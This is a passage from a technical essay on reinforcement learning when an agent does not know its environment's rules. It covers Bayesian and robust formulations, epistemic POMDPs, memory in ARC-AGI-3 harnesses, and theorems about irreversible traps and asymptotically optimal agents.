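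The most ambitious way to leave room for the real environment is a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. If the real environment is computable, the prior includes it, although no program can compute the prior exactly. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed languages in which the shortest programs describe a world where any departure from a certain policy ends all reward forever. An agent with this prior keeps to the policy for as long as it expects even a little reward from it. The policy can be any computable one, including a very lazy one. Because the agent never departs from the policy, it never gets evidence that departing is safe. A universal prior can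 therefore include the real environment without ensuring that the agent identifies it.

An agent can also do without a prior. In a *robust MDP*, it has a set 𝒯 of possible transition functions, with no probabilities attached, and it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. The standard version assumes the worst separately at every step:

$$V(s) = \max_a\,\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

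Such an agent doesn't fit the argument, because a POMDP needs a starting belief and the agent has none. At the levers, the worst outcome of either pull is the wreck, so the agent will walk away if it can do so for 0 points. It won't test the levers first, because the formula allows them to swap after every reading.

If the agent instead assumes that one unknown function holds throughout, testing until one side leads by three guarantees an average of 5.16 points whichever function it is. The worst-case agent and the agent with a prior of ½ should behave identically here because the problem is symmetrical, but most problems aren't. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the existing non-Bayesian methods for handling errors in a model as either very conservative or computationally infeasible. The first description fits the agent that declines a game worth 5.16 points. But their survey argues for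 Bayesian methods, and a designer without a trustworthy prior may prefer caution.

### A hidden part that never moves

Another objection is that a transition function isn't a situation, because an agent can't be in one, leave it, and come back, as it can with a corridor.

The agent needs to know which lever leads to the prize to predict what its actions will do, and that is enough to make this fact part of the state. Dimitrakakis (2008), in *Exploration in POMDPs*, classifies an unknown MDP as a special kind of POMDP in which the visible part of the state changes and the hidden part stays fixed. He adds that in most applications of POMDPs, the hidden part changes too.

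In practice, an agent that is lost can sometimes change its situation into one it recognises. A robot that doesn't know where it is in a square room can drive forward until it hits a wall, turn, and follow the wall into a corner, reducing its uncertainty partly by moving. The agent at the levers can't change the unknown rule into one it knows, so it can only find out which rule it has. If it could rewire the levers, the wiring would be an ordinary part of the state. Dimitrakakis also observed that most methods for solving known POMDPs were built to track a changing state, and so weren't directly suitable for exploration.

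Many cases lie between a rule that never changes and a tiger that moves every round. For example, the two levers could swap roles after each pull with a fixed probability that the agent knows. This is the two-lever problem if the probability is 0, and the two-door problem if it is ½, because the prize is then equally likely to be on either side in every round.

| Chance of a swap after each pull | What the agent does first in later rounds | Average points in each later round | Total for ten rounds |
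|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pulls the lever it knows | 10 | 95.2 |
| 1% | Pulls the lever that last led to the prize | 8.9 | 85.3 |
| 10% | Tests | 6.46 | 63.3 |
| 50% | Tests | 5.16 | 51.6 |

With a 10% chance of a swap, the agent should return to the old lever only once the lamp favours it by two, and switch to the other only if the lamp favours that one by four. Even this moderate rate of change removes almost three-quarters of the advantage a permanent rule has over the tiger problem.

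Real machines often fall in the middle. Slade and colleagues consider robots whose dynamics change when a load shifts or the surroundings change. They add the unknown parameters to the state alongside the robot's position and allow them to drift, so that one filter can track both. The calculation is the same whether the designer calls such a parameter a slowly changing rule or a slowly moving state. The premise about the hidden part therefore still holds despite the objection, but the label "hidden state" doesn't indicate how long the agent's knowledge will remain useful, which is the only thing that varies in the table.

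### Solving the enlarged problem

The enlarged problem has known dynamics, but this is of little use if nobody can solve it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count up to S^t hyperstates after t steps if every state can lead to every other. For an MDP with 100 states, that is 10²⁰ after ten steps, and the agent's choice of actions increases it further. Cleynen and colleagues bound the total for a run of H steps by

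$$S\times H^{S^2A}$$

which for the two states and two actions of the corridor problem is already 200 million when H = 10. Far fewer of these are actually reachable, but the bound shows how quickly the problem grows. In an early paper, Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, called the general problem intractable. The main exception they mention is the *bandit problem*, in which the agent only chooses between uncertain options, like the buttons on the coin machine, and each choice leaves it in the same situation.

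R-max and UCBVI avoid this difficulty because they solve an easier problem. They limit what the agent loses, without computing the best possible way to learn under a given prior. Rewriting an unknown MDP as a POMDP and solving it exactly makes the computation harder than many purposes require.

Arumugam and Singh show that the *information horizon* matters as well as the size of the problem. This is the number of steps an agent could need, in the worst case, before it has nothing left to learn. After that point, the counts or beliefs no longer change, and the agent can use the ordinary table for the MDP it has identified. An agent that has pulled a lever once has reached this point. If an environment's rules are quick to learn, the designer needs to plan over beliefs for only a short time, however long the run is.

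Designers can also use an approximation such as Thompson sampling, which takes little computation because it solves only one ordinary MDP at a time. However, it ignores what the agent will learn later. Guez and colleagues give an example in their 2014 paper. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and the reward is equally likely to be at either end. The agent learns where the reward is only by reaching an end. If it samples a new model at every step, it keeps changing direction. With ten squares on each side, it takes 100 steps on average to reach an end and 110 to reach the reward. An agent that picks a direction and sticks to it needs 20 on average to reach the reward.

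The algorithm that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, called BAMCP, looks further ahead:

1. It draws one transition function at random from the agent's current beliefs.
2. It simulates a run with that function, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
3. It uses the simulated rewards to update the average for each action it took.
4. It repeats this until time runs out, and then the agent takes the action with the highest average.

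Each simulation uses a single model, but the averages combine many models, so an action can score highly because of what it reveals. Guez and colleagues proved that the chosen action converges to the best one as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze benchmark, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP earned about 965 points, compared with 818 for the next best method tested. It also handled a grid with infinitely many squares. So although the exact solution is intractable in general, useful approximations exist for some fairly large problems.

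### Averages and single cases

Even an exact solution is optimal only on average under the prior. Suppose the agent at the levers starts out 99% sure that the left lever leads to the prize. Its best policy for a single round is to pull the left lever without testing, which earns an expected 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points under its prior. It earns 10 if the prize is on the left, but is certain to lose 100 if the prize is on the right. Better planning can't prevent that loss, because the policy is already optimal for that prior. Testing until one side leads by three would earn 5.16 on average wherever the prize is, but the Bayesian agent gives up that protection because 5.16 is less than the 8.9 it expects from not testing.

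Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the 99% means. If a factory makes the levers and wires 99 in 100 the same way, a company with thousands of such agents will earn about 8.9 points per agent in the first round. The prior is then a fact about the world, like the probabilities in the transition function, and the enlarged environment is known in the same sense as the room with the wooden doors. Something similar can hold in Cleynen and colleagues' example of treating a cancer patient whose risk of relapse may differ from other people's. Records of earlier patients can supply the starting counts, and a hospital that treats many patients has reason to care about the average.

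For such a designer, unknown rules are a kind of hidden state, though the calculation may be too long to finish, and what the agent learns about the rules stays true for longer than what it learns about the tiger's location. But often the 99% is only someone's opinion about one pair of levers. The designer can still write down the POMDP, and an agent that accepts the opinion should follow the POMDP's solution. The probabilities are then known only in the sense that somebody chose them. A designer who needs a policy that works whichever way the levers are wired can't get it from the prior, and has to work out what holds for every transition function that might be true.

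## Why an agent that sees everything may still need memory

The agent at the glass doors could play perfectly from a table with two rows, one for each position of the tiger. Something similar is true of every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and never chooses at random. In each state, this policy takes the action

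$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

An agent that remembers its whole history can't do better than the policy π*. Suppose such an agent acts as it likes for n steps and then receives a final reward equal to V* of the state it has reached. By the Bellman equation, an action's reward plus the discounted V* of the next state is on average at most V* of the current state. Applying this n times shows that the agent's discounted total, including the final reward, is on average at most V* of its starting state. Discounting multiplies the final reward by γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the rewards from the agent's actions alone can't average more than V*. The policy π* achieves exactly V* because it takes the best action at every step.

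The theorem holds for an MDP whether or not anyone knows its rules. But π* depends on T, so an agent that doesn't know T can't work out which policy is optimal.

### Two buttons and one bit of memory

The earlier machine has two unlabelled buttons, one that always pays a coin and one that never does. It always looks the same, so there is one state, and the agent sees it. Each button is equally likely to be the one that pays, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

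An agent that knows which button pays earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 coins. An agent that doesn't know, but remembers the result of its first press, earns half a coin on average from that press and a full coin from every later one, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. An agent without memory has to press the left button with the same probability p every time. It averages p coins per press if the left button pays and 1 − p if the right one does. The two cases are equally likely, so it averages half a coin per press whatever p is, for a discounted total of 5.

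The best policy for either wiring is to keep pressing one button, which needs no memory. Memory helps only because the agent has to find out which wiring it faces. The theorem applies again in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, but the state includes the agent's counts, and the agent must remember them to know the current state.

The environment can hold the record instead of the agent. If a light stayed on above any button that had given a reward, the agent could see which button to press. A learning algorithm can also store what it has found in the policy. Q-learning, for example, updates its table of action values after each step, so the policy may depend only on the current state and still reflect earlier experience. The policy can no longer store anything new once training ends and the designer freezes it.

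### What training leaves uncertain

Designers often train an agent on a limited set of levels and then use it in new ones without further training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this makes even a fully visible task partially observable in effect. Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in each zoo it visits. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by peeking. The map shows the full state, but the robot still doesn't know where the otters are because it hasn't learned enough about how maps work.

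Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. It is the POMDP with a hidden transition function described earlier, except that rewards may also differ between the candidate MDPs. Each episode takes place in one MDP drawn from the agent's beliefs after training, and the agent doesn't see which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected reward in the new level equals its value in the epistemic POMDP.

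The main difference from earlier Bayesian work is that the agent has only one test episode, so it has no long run in which to make up for early losses. This makes methods such as Thompson sampling less suitable, because they explore thoroughly for the sake of later reward.

### Guessing the same image again

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with photographs of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees an image and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses a point and lets the agent guess again at the same image, for up to 20 guesses. They trained the agent on 10,000 images with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

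In training, the image determines the right answer, so the best policy gives one answer per image. On a new image, the trained agent either answered correctly at first or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Two variants matched it in training but did better on new images. One guessed randomly after its first mistake, and the other tried each category at most once, from most to least likely.

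If the agent's first guess is right 90% of the time, repeating it loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points per image. Guessing at random after a mistake loses about 0.88, and eliminating wrong answers loses at most 0.5, even if the agent ranks the other nine categories no better than chance.

The elimination strategy needs memory, because the image stays the same while the best guess changes. An agent without memory should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs. If it guesses the right category with probability π, it makes 1/π − 1 wrong guesses on average before getting it right. To minimise wrong guesses, it should therefore minimise the sum of p/π over all categories, where p is its belief in each, and the minimum has π proportional to √p. Suppose there are only two categories, with beliefs of 90% and 10%, and no time limit. The agent should guess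 them with probabilities of 75% and 25%, which gives 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 if it had memory.

Randomness helps here, though it didn't with the buttons, because the episode ends after one correct guess and the agent never has to find the right answer again.

### Actions that are wrong in every candidate world

Standard training looks for a policy that is optimal in some MDP. Such a policy can do badly on average even if it is optimal in nearly all the candidate MDPs. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of them and loses 200 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the MDPs, but it averages −1.01 points per step across all of them, which is worse than tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to take it.

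Ghosh and colleagues also show that the best policy under uncertainty may use only actions that are suboptimal in every possible world. Their example has two equally likely worlds and three actions. The first action earns 1 point in world A and loses 2 in world B, the second does the reverse, and the third earns nothing in either. An agent that knew its world would never choose the third action. But for an agent that doesn't know and has no memory, the first two actions each average −½ points, so the third is best.

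The proof covers only policies without memory, and in this example memory removes the effect. An agent that can see and remember its rewards should try the first action once and then stay with whichever action earns a point. With γ = 0.9, this strategy is worth −0.5 + 9 = 8.5. The two-lever problem covers agents with memory, which the proof leaves out. An agent that knows the levers never runs the test, since testing loses a point and tells it nothing new, but an agent with perfect memory that doesn't know the levers should start with the test. So the claim also holds for agents with memory, at least for single actions, because some actions are useful only for what they reveal.

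Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues consider a tree in which the agent turns left or right at each of n levels, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right. Without memory, the best policy picks a side at random at the top and then keeps turning the same way, which it can do because its position in the tree shows its first choice. It reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also turned the wrong way 10% of the time at every later level, its success rate in a 20-level tree would fall to about 7%. The agent should be random where it is uncertain and consistent elsewhere, and training that encourages randomness everywhere can't produce this.

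### Training on four versions of the evidence

Nobody can compute the full epistemic POMDP for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP:

1. It draws four random samples of the training levels, with replacement, so each sample repeats some levels and leaves out others.
2. It trains one policy on each sample, using a standard algorithm called PPO.
3. It builds a combined policy by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.
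4. During training, it penalises each of the four policies for differing from the combined one.

The LEEP experiments used four games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. Over five runs, LEEP scored higher than PPO in new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it scored about the same, with less variation between runs. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's performance in new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

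Training four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less, so averaging over several policies explains part of the gain. LEEP's combined policy chooses actions from the current image alone, so the experiment tests whether an agent should hedge when it is uncertain, not whether it should remember what it has tried. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate the agent's beliefs.

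Later work on Procgen supports the idea that an uncertain agent should act differently from a confident one. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), Ev Zisselman and colleagues trained several policies and had the agent explore whenever the policies disagreed. After training on 200 levels of each game, it solved 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yiding Jiang, Zico Kolter and Roberta Raileanu argue that agents also generalise poorly because they explore too little in training, and so miss facts that they don't need there but do need in new levels. The two explanations are compatible, since wider exploration in training leaves the agent uncertain among fewer candidate worlds.

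### A test with unstated rules

The most prominent test of agents in unfamiliar worlds is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so both the dynamics and the reward function are unknown. Later levels add new rules and combine them with earlier ones. The Foundation has published 25 of the games and keeps the rest private.

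The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent gets a score of

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. Ten members of the public try each game, and h is the median number of actions among those who finish the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people finish. Reasoning between turns doesn't count as an action. The score therefore measures the cost of ignorance in trials, and an agent can do as much computation as it likes without losing points.

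These games show most of their state, but not all of it. The designers checked each game with a program that maps the states players can reach and identifies each state by "the returned frame and hidden state", so two identical frames can be different states. In g50t, for example, a grey clone replays the player's earlier moves, so a player who has forgotten those moves can't predict where it will go. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) report in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the last level of another game, ls20, showed only part of the scene. An agent may therefore need memory in ARC-AGI-3 both to learn the rules and to track what the frame doesn't show, and the scores don't separate these two uses.

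Rudakov and colleagues built an agent whose memory is unusually easy to inspect. For each frame it has seen, it records which actions it has tried and which frame each one led to, but it learns no general rules. It then heads for the nearest frame with an untried action. In a preview with 52 levels across six games, it solved 19 levels with 4,000 actions per game, while an agent acting at random solved 9. Part of this gain came from picking out objects worth clicking on.

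A programming mistake showed this more clearly. In the official evaluation, the program failed to record actions that restarted a level, so the agent kept treating them as untried and taking them again. It solved 12 levels across the three private games, compared with a median of 16 in Rudakov and colleagues' own runs. The agent saw the same frame each time but had no record of having tried the action.

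### Does retained memory explain the scores?

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four leading language models. To play, a language model needs a *harness*, a program that shows it each frame, passes on its actions, and determines how much of the earlier turns it can still see.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the difficulty to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. If each cell of the grid takes one character, that limit allows about 42 frames, fewer than some levels require. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which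 summarises a conversation that has become too long. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending features of its own product, and it used the public games, which are easier than the private ones. But the Foundation later found an effect in the same direction on the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and uses compaction.

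| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from reasoning more at each turn. More reasoning at each turn raised its Standard score by 24 points, but even at maximum effort that score was far below the one it achieved at medium effort with its reasoning preserved. We can't tell from the right-hand column whether more reasoning also helps when memory is good, because the scores there are already close to the maximum.

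It is harder to tell what the model needed to remember, because the discarded reasoning contains both conclusions about the rules and half-finished plans. Until the harness began deleting messages, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and their results, so in principle it could have worked out the rules again at every turn. OpenAI reports that the model was doing something like this, and that it spent less time thinking before each action once it could see its earlier thoughts. Retaining the reasoning seems to have saved the model from recalculating its beliefs, while compaction helped it keep evidence it would otherwise have lost. OpenAI published only the combined gain, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed.

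Memory alone also leaves much of the difference between harnesses unexplained. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% on the public games with harnesses that people had refined, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Those harnesses can also supply tools for planning or reading the grid. But some of the improvement may be specific to the public games. When Lehmann and Vahdati had models revise harnesses using the results of five games, scores rose by 8.4 points on those games but only 2.8 on twenty others, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

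*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) comes closer to separating memory from the choice of what to try. Its system stores every move and its result, and writes a program that predicts what each action will do. It also counts the effects of each action on each type of object, much as an agent with a Dirichlet prior would, and uses the counts to find actions that it has rarely tried or whose results it can't explain. With Opus 4.8 as the underlying model, the system scored 78.4% on the public games. Without the counts, it still stored every move but scored 58.2%. In several games, this version repeated similar sequences and never tried the interaction it needed, so a complete history was not enough for it to notice what it had missed.

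Courtis and colleagues also removed the system's written notes, which hold unconfirmed explanations and unanswered questions. In tests on g50t, the system then needed more actions and more text early on, when it still knew little about the game. These results suggest that an agent benefits from remembering both the rules and how uncertain it is about them.

### How people and models discover rules

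Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public games. They collected 144 successful games from 64 people, averaging about 950 actions each, and compared them with published records of language models. For most comparisons they used 119 successful games by models with specially built harnesses.

People recognised only 4% of the rules before first seeing them take effect, and the models recognised between 7% and 11%, depending on the system. Players therefore had to learn nearly all the rules from experience. On average, people recognised a rule about 91 actions after it first took effect, and the models about 24 actions after, so players saw the evidence long before they drew the conclusion.

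Only about 9% of people's actions and 12% of the models' actions served purely to gather information. Another 28% of people's actions and 31% of the models' both gathered information and pursued a goal. Among all actions meant at least partly to gather information, about half in each group tested a specific idea. People explored without a specific idea in 41% of cases, compared with 11% for the models.

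After recognising all the main rules of a level, people still needed another 95 actions on average to complete it, and the models needed 49. People made 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal and stated 15 firm but wrong conclusions about the rules. The models made 822 failed attempts and stated 593 wrong conclusions. Planning was therefore a large part of the difficulty for both groups. The comparison of wrong conclusions is weak because models write their beliefs down in notes and code, while people leave many of theirs unspoken.

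The study has other limits. It includes only games that players completed, so it can't show how often poor memory causes failure. The instructions also asked people to value detailed commentary over speed, which may have affected how many actions they took. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked 100 labels for recognised rules and found 97 correct.

People recovered from 916 of their 1,002 failed attempts. The games make this fairly easy, because a player can restart a level at any time, and some games have an undo button.

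## What cannot be guaranteed when mistakes are irreversible

A robot that drives off a pier usually can't restart or undo its mistake. A *trap* is a state, or a set of states, that gives poor reward and that the agent can't leave. Traps are a particular problem for an agent that doesn't know the rules, because it may have no way to find the traps except by trying actions.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with a small example. An agent has two actions. One leads to Heaven, where it gets a high reward at every step forever, and the other to Hell, where it gets a low reward forever. The agent can see both actions and always knows which state it is in, but it has no information about which action leads where.

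The example goes back at least to 2000, when Marcus Hutter used it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the run lasts T steps. In world A the first action leads to Heaven, and in world B the second one does. The agent has the same history in both worlds before it acts, so it must choose the first action with the same probability p in both. Its expected total reward is pT in A and (1 − p)T in B. These add up to T, so at least one of them is no more than T/2. An agent that knew the rules would get T in either world, so the learner's regret is at least T/2 in one of them. The learner gets the best guarantee by choosing each action with probability 1/2, while an agent that doesn't randomise gets no reward in one of the worlds.

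In the two-lever example with the repair crew, an agent without a test would lose 55 points on average on its first pull and nothing afterwards. In Heaven or Hell, the loss grows with the length of the run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that if traps are possible and the agent has no other help, no algorithm can guarantee *sublinear* regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the length of the run. This is true even if there are only two possible environments and both are deterministic.

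A better sensor wouldn't help, because the agent already sees the whole state. The two worlds differ only in their transition functions, and the agent can't perceive that difference before its first action. A designer could add the true transition function to the state, as in the POMDP with the hidden θ, and an agent that saw the whole enlarged state would know what to do. But no ordinary sensor measures a transition function. More memory and faster computers wouldn't help either, because the agent has no evidence yet to store or analyze.

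### How most guarantees leave traps out

R-max, UCBVI and similar algorithms are proven to learn, so their proofs must somehow avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. One way is to assume that the environment is *communicating*, which means that from any state some policy leads to any other. Some researchers call much the same condition *ergodic*. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) measures regret in such environments against an agent that knows everything in advance. This standard is strict, but a learner that can always get back from a mistake loses only the reward it misses on the way.

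The same paper treats the class of possible environments as the agent's assumptions about its actual environment. On this view, an agent that can assume its environment is communicating already knows that no action is fatal, which is an important fact about the dynamics.

The assumption can also be true but of little use. Suppose Hell has an exit that takes 10,000 steps to reach. The environment can now be communicating, and a wrong first action loses the agent about 10,000 points however long the run lasts. But if the run lasts only 10,000 steps, those are all the points the agent could have earned.

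Another way is to restart the environment after each episode. If Heaven or Hell restarts every 100 steps, the agent loses at most 100 points and then knows which action to take. Kosoy objects that this allows any number of fatal mistakes in training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spaceship or a surgical patient if no simulator is accurate enough to train in.

The least obvious way is to change the agent's benchmark to the best policy *from the states the agent has reached*, as in guarantees that Plaut and colleagues describe. An agent in Hell earns very little, but no policy could earn more from there, so the agent has no further regret. R-max's guarantee has this form.

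Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* likewise counts the wrong first action as one error, whereas a comparison from the start would count the reward from every later step as lost. Hutter calls this fairer in a sense, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That seems right as a judgement of the agent, but it doesn't reduce the loss to the robot's owner. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

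*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) also points out that learning theorists usually want the *average* regret per step to go to zero, which allows the total to grow without limit. Suppose regret measures the added risk of a catastrophe and totals √T after T steps. After 10,000 steps the average is only 0.01, but an agent that ran an independent 1% risk at each of those steps would have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of surviving them all. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want total regret to go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

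### An agent that has to try everything

Since no agent can guarantee good results from the start, we might ask only that it eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. This is *asymptotic optimality*. Formally, a policy π is asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1, for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here ν is an environment and h_t is the agent's history up to step t. V^π is the value of following policy π from then on, and V* is the value of following the best policy instead. Both are scaled so that 1 means getting the highest possible reward at every step. The set 𝓜 contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including those with hidden states, changing rules and traps.

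Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest demand is dangerous. Their only assumption about the true environment, which they call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may get the highest reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time. They show that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

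If the event is the agent's own destruction, eventually either something destroys the agent or the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can normally destroy itself if it tries.

The proof uses a lemma that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot can press a red button every day, and each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying it. It presses the button 20 times, survives, gains nothing, and never presses it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the 21st press, and then give the highest reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to 𝓜.

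The robot never presses the button a 21st time, so it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, the best policy is worth 1 every day because Heaven is one press away. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must press the button again, and the same argument applies after any number of presses. If each press carries a 1% risk, the agent's chance of surviving is 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero as the presses continue.

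As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something, but he thought flying was unlikely and never jumped, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump.

The theorem is compatible with the agent meeting its guarantee, because V* in the formula depends on the history. Once the agent is trapped, V* is the value of the best policy *from the trap*. If all future rewards are zero, the best policy and the agent both earn zero, so there is no gap between them. Cohen and colleagues write that the trapped agent "is (finally) acting optimally".

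They also tested approximate versions of three agents with this kind of guarantee in a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave −30 points per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trap was worth −3,000 points, while the best source of reward was worth at most 75. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. The test was harsh, since traps were common and the agents planned only six steps ahead. But the agents' models allowed for traps, and their design required them to explore anyway.

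### What a critic can reject

The easiest assumption to attack seems to be that the agent rules out no computable environment in advance. The robot has to press the button a 21st time only because it must do well in a world where that press leads to Heaven. In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader objected that the agent must also prepare for universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" it won't happen, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

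The theorem's proof fails if 𝓜 contains no world in which the 21st press leads to Heaven, and the robot can then leave the button alone. But a smaller set doesn't necessarily make a guarantee possible, because the Heaven or Hell problem needs only two worlds. The designer would have to rule out whichever of the two is not the real one, and that takes knowledge of the environment.

Rejecting the No Heaven assumption helps less. An agent that had reached a Heaven, where it could get near-maximal reward forever, could safely stop exploring, but few designers can provide one. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything whether or not a Heaven is within reach.

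A more practical objection is that the theorem gives no time frame. The agent may press the button less and less often, and its owner may retire it long before the fatal press. "Inaccessible" also covers some harmless cases. If someone removes the red button, the robot loses one way of destroying itself, but we wouldn't normally call it incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. The theorem is most worrying for an agent that acts for a very long time in a world nobody can make safe.

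A critic can also give up asymptotic optimality and ask for an agent that does best on average under its prior. Such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior puts a probability of ½ on that step never coming. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled as before, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that it always will. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes the certain ½ at every step after that. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out.

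### The levers without a repair crew

Whether an agent with a prior avoids danger depends on the payoffs as well as on its beliefs. Suppose nobody clears away the wreck at the two levers, so that finding it loses 100 points and ends the run. There are 100 rounds ahead, without discounting, and each lever is equally likely to lead to the prize. If the agent has no test, pulling a lever blindly is worth

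$$0.5\times 1000 - 0.5\times 100 = 450$$

Walking away earns nothing, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls a lever and accepts an even chance of ruin. With N rounds left, a blind pull has an expected value of 5N − 50 points, so the agent would walk away with fewer than ten rounds left and take the risk with more than ten. It is more willing to gamble when it has a longer future to lose, because the prize grows with the number of rounds while the penalty stays at 100. If it could earn a safe 6 points per round elsewhere, it would leave the levers alone, since 100 rounds would earn it 600 points, compared with an expected 450 from a blind pull. The prior, which is the same in all these cases, lets the agent calculate the risk but doesn't make it cautious. A designer could make this agent refuse the blind pull by setting the penalty for a wreck above 1,000 points.

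The test changes the result completely:

| Lead at which the agent pulls | Chance of a wreck | Average number of tests | Value over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 450 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | 834 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.68 | 964.1 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.24 | 989.7 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.70 | 993.2 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7.14 | 992.7 |

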